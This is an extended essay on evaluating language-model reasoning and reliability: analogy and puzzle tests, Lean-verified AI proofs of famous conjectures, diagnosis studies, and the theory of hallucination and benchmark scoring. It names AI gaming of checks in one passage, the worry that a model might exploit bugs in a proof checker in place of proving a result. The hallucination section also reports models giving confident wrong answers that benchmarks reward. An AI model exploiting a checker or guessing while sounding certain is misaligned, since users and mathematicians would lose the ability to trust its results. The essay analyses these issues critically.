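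In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on four sets of analogy problems. Some used strings of letters. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "pqrs" should change to "pqrt". Martha Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet to test whether the model had grasped the idea or was relying on the familiar one.

Suppose the letters "e" and "m" swap places in the alphabet, so that "m" follows "d" and "e" follows "l". If "bcd" changes to "bcm", then "jkl" should change to "jke", but someone who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will say "jkm". Lewis and Mitchell also replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. According to Mitchell, people did about as well on these versions as on the originals, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. The results were similar on most of the other analogy problems.

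Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the problems about as well as people did. This is a good reply to doubts about whether the model can see the analogy, but it is less helpful for judging what the network can do by itself.

These scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026, because a reasoning model can write out the altered alphabet and count along it in its chain of thought, which GPT-3 had no training to do. Mitchell told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that people deal with novelty using world models and analogy, and that she still didn't think language models had that capacity. Her group's newer grid puzzles are better evidence for this view than the letter strings, because they test models from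 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers made puzzles larger instead of rewording them. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes

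2ⁿ − 1 moves

That is 31 moves for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving the models a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

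Alex Lawsen soon published a reply that listed Claude as a co-author. He argued that the models could not have written out the longest solutions. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for fifteen discs takes over 300,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the solution for ten discs would have fitted easily and the models failed on that puzzle too.

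But a long list of moves also gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, the probability of getting all 1,023 right is about 0.36 (0.999¹⁰²³). For fifteen discs, the probability is practically zero. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly would probably also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

Lawsen also pointed out that some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat with three seats can't get six or more pairs of people across under the rules, but the researchers still counted the models' failures on these puzzles. This is an embarrassing flaw in the test, although Claude had already failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

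When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, the models wrote one. Programming textbooks often include such a program, so this is weak evidence of reasoning, but it does show that the models had access to a correct method, even if they couldn't carry it out for thousands of moves.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave a small model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. The puzzle is therefore no longer beyond systems built around a language model, whether they use votes or run a program. Whether a network can write out a thousand moves unaided is a separate question, and it matters little when the network can use a computer.

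Output limits still affect tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven public reasoning models on logic problems and counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its output limit before finishing. Phi4-reasoning-plus often reached the limit even on problems of moderate size. The test does guard against lucky guesses, because a model that says a problem has a solution must also produce one, which software checks.

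### Marking people and machines by the same standard

Around 1980 French researchers told primary school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most children calculated an answer from the numbers. Teachers took this as a sign that children learn to expect every number in a school problem to matter, rather than as proof that they cannot reason. A model that subtracts the small kiwis from the total may have learned the same expectation from the same kind of problem.

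*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) objects that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Psychologists use it to question both successes and failures, since a student may pass a test by cheating or fail one because of nerves. Researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to question successes.

People and models are also often tested under different conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while a model gets only the question. A model may also fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. But models sometimes have the advantage. Those in GSM-Symbolic received eight worked examples before each question, and a language model may have read more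 school mathematics than any teacher.

In the ConceptARC study, people failed more than a quarter of puzzles designed to be easy for them, but nobody concluded that people lack abstract reasoning. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in a *Nature* commentary, quoted by Daily Nous, that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

It is reasonable to accept weaker evidence about people because we have long experience of which human abilities go together. If a new accountant can explain depreciation clearly, she can probably calculate it, because other people who could explain it could usually calculate it too. This is what Mancoridis and colleagues mean when they say that exams rely on the ways people misunderstand things. We have much less such experience with language models, and it goes out of date with each new model.

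Even if people and models made the same number of mistakes, the models' mistakes could be harder to predict. This is a strong reason to test a model directly on the task it will do, but a weaker reason to deny that it understands, because a system could understand something and still have unfamiliar gaps in its understanding.

### When models pass

If failing a test is evidence that a system doesn't understand, passing it must be some evidence that it does. Sceptics sometimes say, once models pass a test, that it never measured understanding. They may be right, but then the earlier failures weren't evidence of a lack of understanding either. As an invented example, suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a system understands arithmetic, and that it has a 0.9 chance of passing a test if it understands and a 0.3 chance if it merely imitates. If it fails, the probability that it understands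 falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.13. If it passes, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75.

A test can become less informative, though, if developers train models on similar questions. An imitator's chance of passing might then rise to 0.7, and a pass would raise the probability that the model understands only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. A sceptic can therefore give the early failures more weight than a later pass, if there is some reason to think imitation has become easier.

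The best reason to say that a model is only imitating would be an identified shortcut. Pfungst found the cue that let the horse Hans seem to count, and showed that Hans failed without it. The researchers who removed the diagrams did the same for an AI system. If nobody can find a shortcut, and a model also does well on questions written after its training, "it is only imitating" no longer predicts anything that "it understands" doesn't. The two claims could still differ about consciousness or about what the model's words refer to, but these tests can't settle those questions.

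By this standard, the best models of 2026 have at least a functional understanding of school arithmetic. The evidence on whether they can infer a new rule and use it in several ways is more mixed, and it depends on tests that few people have taken. Anyone who plans to use a model can avoid part of this uncertainty by testing it on the intended task instead of asking it to explain the task. A shop that wants a model to handle refunds should have it decide some old cases, because a perfect summary of the refund policy doesn't show that the model will follow it.

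## Whether the models can be relied on for complex reasoning

Someone who wants help with complex reasoning usually doesn't have the answer yet, so they can't test a model the way a shop can test one on old refund cases whose correct outcomes it knows. Floridi warned against relying on language models for such reasoning in 2023, and he, Morley and two other colleagues made a fuller case in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025). They argue that a model draws words at random from learned probabilities, that the result merely resembles reasoning, and that such a model "proves nothing". Within a year, AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had settled several other famous problems in mathematics.

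### Bob and the spilt coffee

The reasoning they have in mind is abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for inferring a possible cause from an effect. A man comes home, finds his lawn wet and supposes that it has rained. The pattern is:

If A, then B. B is true. So perhaps A is true.

Concluding from a wet lawn that it rained would be a fallacy as a proof, because a sprinkler also makes a lawn wet. In inference to the best explanation, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman popularised in 1965, the reasoner also compares the possible explanations. If there are footprints by the window and a laptop is missing, a burglar may have taken it or a friend may have borrowed it. A broken lock would suggest a burglar, but an apologetic message from the friend would overturn that conclusion.

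Floridi and colleagues divide such reasoning into proposing hypotheses and verifying them, and think that language models only propose them. In their invented example, a user tells a model that Alice found Bob passed out in the kitchen beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model replies that Bob may have slipped on the coffee and hit his head, or may have fainted and dropped the cup, and it ranks the first explanation higher. In their view, the model is only repeating a familiar kind of story, and its ranking is wrong if Bob is diabetic and fainted.

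Bayes' theorem shows what verification would add:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Bob slipped and a 0.4 probability that he had a diabetic faint. She then pricks his finger and finds his blood sugar is very low. This result has a probability of 0.01 if he slipped and 0.5 if he had a diabetic faint. The products are 0.006 and 0.2, so the probability of a faint rises to 0.2/0.206, or about 0.97.

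The main thing missing in this example is access to Bob. A model that only continues a text can't prick his finger, but neither can a doctor who hears the riddle at a dinner party, and she would probably also offer a guess or two.

Floridi and colleagues accept that a model can check its hypotheses if people add other systems to it, but say that this "only proves the point". It would prove the point if the added system did the reasoning, but a blood sugar meter only supplies a number. Something still has to decide to use the meter and work out what the number means for the two explanations.

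### Solved examples and hidden scratchpads

Language models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tasks, which is odd if they don't reason. Floridi and colleagues reply that a model may have been trained on many similar problems. They compare it to a student who has seen so many solved examples that he can match a new problem to an old one, but who gets stuck when the format changes. They add that a model may combine several approaches from its training text, which makes it more robust, just as a stack of paper is harder to tear than a single sheet.

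This is a plausible account of how GPT-4 passed professional exams, and some of the tests with reworded problems support it. A system that works this way should do badly on problems that nobody has solved.

They also consider the objection that newer models may work differently. They answer that GPT-5.1, OpenAI's latest model when they wrote, still predicts tokens, and that its "reasoning" consists of hidden tokens it uses as a scratchpad before it answers. They argue that adding a separate engine for abduction would only confirm that the tokens had not been enough. They also say that nothing extraordinary has been added to each new GPT apart from scale and a wider range of data. That leaves out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a chain of thought for leading to the right result, whether or not it looks like anything a person would write.

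The dispute over chains of thought is about whether the written steps are real inference. Floridi and colleagues think that asking a model to go step by step triggers a style of writing that tends to come before correct answers in the training text, rather than a deduction. Someone who disagrees can accept that the model produces one token at a time and still argue that it is reasoning. A clerk doing long multiplication on paper also writes one symbol at a time, and he needs the intermediate results he has already written down.

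An argument's validity depends only on its steps, so a model can write a valid proof without having used those steps to reach its conclusion. It has inferred the conclusion only if the conclusion came from the steps. When Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation, the written steps matched it on an easy square root, but not on a cosine that the model couldn't calculate. So the same model may infer its answer to one problem and only appear to on the next, and a reader can't tell which from the text. A reader who has to rely on the answer can still check whether the steps are valid, and in mathematics, software can do the checking.

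### Problems with no solution to copy

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026). The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

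On 24 November OpenAI released another result, a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under constraints such as a budget or a limited stock of flour. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) lists this as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly, and that the main result has a computer-checked proof.

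The result that is easiest to check is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which someone found with Anthropic's model Fable by July. The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The partial derivatives of this map form a small table with a determinant of

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes this one by sending (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map will undo the original. A counterexample has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. To check one, we only have to work out the determinant and apply the map to the two points. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this counterexample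 is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. This gives about 78,627 primes up to a million, 129 more than the actual 78,498. The hypothesis is that the error up to n is never much larger than √n, which is 1,000 for a million.

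The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

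On 6 October OpenAI published a proof that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. This is much weaker than the full hypothesis. It allows an error of around 10⁷⁰ in estimating the number of primes up to 10⁸⁰, compared with around 10⁴⁰ under the full hypothesis (leaving out smaller factors). But according to the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), most of the hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker result. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who had pioneered some of the techniques in the proof, worked through it with other experts and found no new concepts. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

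On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's note. Alpöge writes that he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas from a much simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. He gives an example that he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The argument involves a sum over the primes up to X, and Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift √X times in a row.

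The psychologist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the proof took months of collaboration and thinks that current AI couldn't have produced it alone. He is probably right about this proof. But according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, most of the 377 results that OpenAI announced in October came from a single prompt. Those less well-known results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help.

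### What a proof checker establishes

Alpöge published no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a proof checker. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, and rewrite 2m + 2n as 2(m + n). The kernel, a small program inside Lean, accepts this step because a rule allows it. If we had written 2(m × n), the kernel would have rejected the proof.

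The code could still prove something other than what people think it proves, and the kernel could have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore certifies four things:

- **The formal statement is the right one.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
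- **The code proves that statement and not a similar one.** Two independent programs compared them.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he came to write one of those two. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner hasn't yet seen a model try this without being asked.

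Some papers released with Lean code have not passed all four checks. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for around 38 of 290 theorems doesn't even state the main result. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for instance, claims to prove the whole conjecture, but the code proves only a corollary.

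Torres also describes a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, so a mathematician who relies on the written version is relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

Nobody could read 17.4 million lines. Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but this removed at most about 8%, and what was left never compiled. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof, cutting it to 76,000 lines within a week of the announcement. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the new version takes an hour or two on a 12-core machine. The team also published an edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations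 for human readers.

Claude's first proof was more than 200 times longer than necessary, which suggests that it had found a way to prove the result without much sense of how to do it concisely. The volunteers discovered that shortening the proof took more than tidying. Sernau's team and Claude had to restructure the argument, and it isn't clear how much of that work each did.

### Finding a proof and checking one

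Floridi could accept all of these results. On his view, the proof checker supplies the verification that language models lack, much as a calculator supplies the arithmetic. This explains well why we can trust the proofs. A model that produces a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts would be of little use by itself, because a reader would have to find the one valid proof in about a hundred. With a checker, the model can try 500 times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

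The record of errors fits this account. Aaronson noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction so far, while several without one had. An expert who read Alpöge's note told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

But a checker only accepts or rejects, so using one doesn't explain how a model comes up with anything worth checking, even the 1% in the invented example above. Lean accepts every valid step, including steps that lead nowhere. Suppose a proof requires 100 choices, each between ten valid steps, and only one of the ten leads towards the theorem. Lean would accept every step along all 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes. A system that finds the right route in a reasonable time must be good at recognising promising steps, and this skill has to come from the model or from the person guiding it.

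Floridi and colleagues attribute good performance to familiar patterns. That explains success on exam questions, but not on a problem that nobody had solved, because the training text contained no solution to it. Their best reply would be that the solution used familiar ideas. The October proof about the zeta function supports this, since it combined well-known ideas, but the experts who had developed some of those ideas hadn't seen how to combine them. If "familiar patterns" includes connections that nobody has made before, the phrase also describes much of human mathematics and no longer gives us a reason to expect a model to fail on new problems.

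Some of the proofs don't look like recombinations. One of OpenAI's October papers proves the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career. She complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help, and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers had been using.

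Luck is an unlikely explanation too. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture from the 1970s about the permanent, a quantity much like the determinant. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n-by-n table is fairly easy to compute, but the conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any power of n. Later the same day OpenAI released its own proof. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the two proofs give different lower bounds, and Anthropic's, with (log n)^(4/3) in the exponent, is slightly stronger than OpenAI's, with (log n)^(5/4).

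The models can also help verify some reasoning. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a different proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models. Masullo considers the draft far from ready, so the problems may not have been hard to find. But the models were helping to check an ordinary written argument, which Lean can't do.

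The second account of these results therefore explains the search better, and Floridi's prediction that models would fail on unfamiliar problems looks wrong for mathematics. The results don't settle whether Claude understands what a prime number is. Someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness, or a link between words and the world, can say that a system without either has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

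### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Aaronson's title about stochastic parrots was a joke at the expense of people who still use the phrase. In an earlier post, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complained about sceptics who respond to each result by saying nobody ever doubted AI could do that. But he doesn't think mathematicians will be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean. He thinks they will want to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years.

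Terence Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. In Torres's summary, a readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first. A readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be something that people can understand and share. A mathematician who can't follow an AI's proof has to trust the software and the people who ran it, instead of seeing for themselves why the theorem is true.

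This is a good reason for mathematicians to want more than a certificate, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. A programmer who only needs to know that a bound on the primes is correct can rely on Lean, which is probably safer than a readable proof that three busy experts have looked through. The certificate is much less useful to someone who wants to prove the next theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers once they understand them, but for now they have the correct answers without that understanding.

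### Where Lean can't help

Marcus doubts that the success in mathematics will carry over to other fields. Mathlib contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years, and medicine and business have nothing like it. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) similarly argues that AI has advanced most where data is plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong. Curing cancer requires experiments on living systems, which can take years however clever the person or machine that designs them.

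There are limits within mathematics as well. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as

y² = x³ − 2

The point (3, 5) is on this curve, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent there meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), whose coordinates are also fractions, and repeating this step gives more such points. The rank of a curve is, roughly, how many independent starting points we need to produce all of them. This curve has rank 1. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that between August and November AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

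The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. They found better examples but didn't settle whether ranks have an upper limit. More records alone couldn't settle it, because each one proves only that a particular rank is possible. Proving that ranks can grow forever, or that they stop somewhere, requires a general argument, which neither people nor AI systems had found.

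Scientific research often has no proof checker, but researchers can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended tasks in AI research, each model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, which separated the choice of experiments from the skill of carrying them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. At that ratio, a result that took the best expert 230 hours of computing would take the model about 100.

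The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. At that rate it grew about tenfold in ten months, so they started at only about a quarter of the best experts' efficiency.

The coding agent supplied the data, but the model had to decide which data would be worth having and what followed from them. Those decisions are much of what Floridi and colleagues mean by verifying a hypothesis, which weakens the objection they could make that the coding agent supplied the missing verification. The study is still a favourable case for the models, because experiments in AI research run on computers and give results quickly. If a model chose equally well among cancer trials, the results would take years.

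Medical diagnosis is closer to the abduction that Floridi and colleagues discuss. They expect a model to miss a very rare disease, or an unusual combination of symptoms, and settle on something more obvious. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study, published in *Science* in October, in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They had to ask questions and order tests to get more information before deciding on a diagnosis.

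| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the hard cases and still got fewer than half as many right as the model did. This is strong evidence against the prediction about unusual diseases, but the comparison has some weaknesses. A hospital would probably call in specialists for such patients, and the model's training data may have included published cases. Simulated patients also answer every question clearly, unlike many real ones.

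The physicians did better on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, as expected, but the AI system did three percentage points worse on the typical cases. That difference is small, and the two sets of cases may differ in ways other than difficulty. Still, it suggests that a doctor can't assume the system is right whenever a case looks easy to her.

The system's 80% also means something different from a similar score in mathematics, where a model can use a proof checker to find its failures and try again. In an emergency department, the system would misdiagnose 20 of every 100 patients, and the score doesn't let anyone identify which 20. The physicians in the study would have misdiagnosed about 53, so the system may well be the better source of a first suggestion. A doctor can often test that suggestion, as Alice did when she measured Bob's blood sugar, and this may be much easier than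 thinking of the right disease.

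## Whether the models can be relied on for authoritative information

A doctor can test a suggested diagnosis by examining the patient, but someone who asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against a parking fine can't tell from the answer "28 days" whether it is right. She has to look up the council's deadline or trust the chatbot. In 2023, when language models often made up references and got plain facts wrong, Floridi advised against relying on them for crucial information. The models of December 2026 make these mistakes much less often, but even the best still give wrong answers to questions they could have declined.

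### Facts with no pattern behind them

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

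Their explanation compares writing a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability, and we can count a statement as accepted if its probability is above a cut-off of 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's errors in writing and in judging are related:

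writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after the initial training on text, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

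Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, which puts the cut-off at 1/364. Every date falls below it, so as a judge the model rejects them all. It therefore misjudges the right date, which makes up half of the test. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or about 0.997. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 0.997.

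The model could reply that it doesn't have the date of birth, but biographies usually include one, so a good imitation of a biography does too.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text helps to estimate how often a model will get facts wrong. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. Turing's method then gives an estimated 20% chance that the next birthday belongs to someone whose birthday the text does not give. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small terms, which lower the figure to 19% for a billion training examples. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

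The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so the true rate may be higher. But the theorem applies only to a model that imitates its training text closely, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a list of questions and answers could answer whatever those cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

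### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often. Kalai and colleagues think it hasn't done so reliably because developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

If wrong answers cost nothing, a guess that is 20% likely to be right scores 0.2 on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that always guesses will therefore beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. For a model that is right with probability p, the average is

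p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. More generally, to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
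| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions, as some national exams do. They think a separate test for hallucination would do less good, because developers would still compete on the other benchmarks.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that these benchmarks reward guessing, not how much of the guessing they cause. Human raters who prefer confident answers to hesitant ones could also encourage guessing. There is some evidence from GPT-4 that post-training in general was part of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities it assigned to its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

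### The charge of bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater offered a different diagnosis in their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit". They use the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A car salesman who will say anything to make a sale may well be right about the brakes, but only by luck.

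Frankfurt adds, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is up to. A chatbot would need intentions to do that. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish hard bullshit, which involves such deception, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact and it cannot care about facts. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something has gone wrong when the model produces a false statement, although the same process produces its true ones.

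The mathematical theory of hallucination supports them up to a point. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 treats only what the training documents contain as true. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even the correct birthday of a baker whom Wikipedia doesn't mention. The 2025 paper allows "error" to mean a falsehood, but it assumes that everything in the training text is true. In both versions, a model that has only learned to predict text gets facts right because its output resembles text in which those facts were right.

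One reply is that models carry information about whether their answers are likely to be correct, so they can to some extent distinguish what they have learned from what they are making up. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which both a model's activations and its answers to questions about its own confidence helped predict its accuracy. The features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar names are another example of such information.

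Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that a model can have the information without caring about it, just as the salesman may know that the brakes are worn and not care. This is close to the situation in the scoring argument, where a model has some measure of its uncertainty but its training has rewarded it for guessing anyway. In that case, though, the indifference results from how developers trained the model, and they can change it. Some of the latest models almost always decline to answer when they don't have the right answer. If these models are still indifferent to truth, their indifference no longer has much effect on what they say.

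It is also unclear whether a system's indifference to the truth makes it unreliable. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but people rely on it because its reading depends on the temperature. Someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot mainly needs to know how closely its answers depend on the facts.

### How often the models of 2026 are wrong

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test that uses the kind of penalty Kalai and colleagues asked for. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The questions are hard enough that only an expert would be likely to know the answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only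 if they are confident. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so a model that declines every question scores 0.

In November 2025 this would have put it in fourth place out of 36. Only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. When it didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions.

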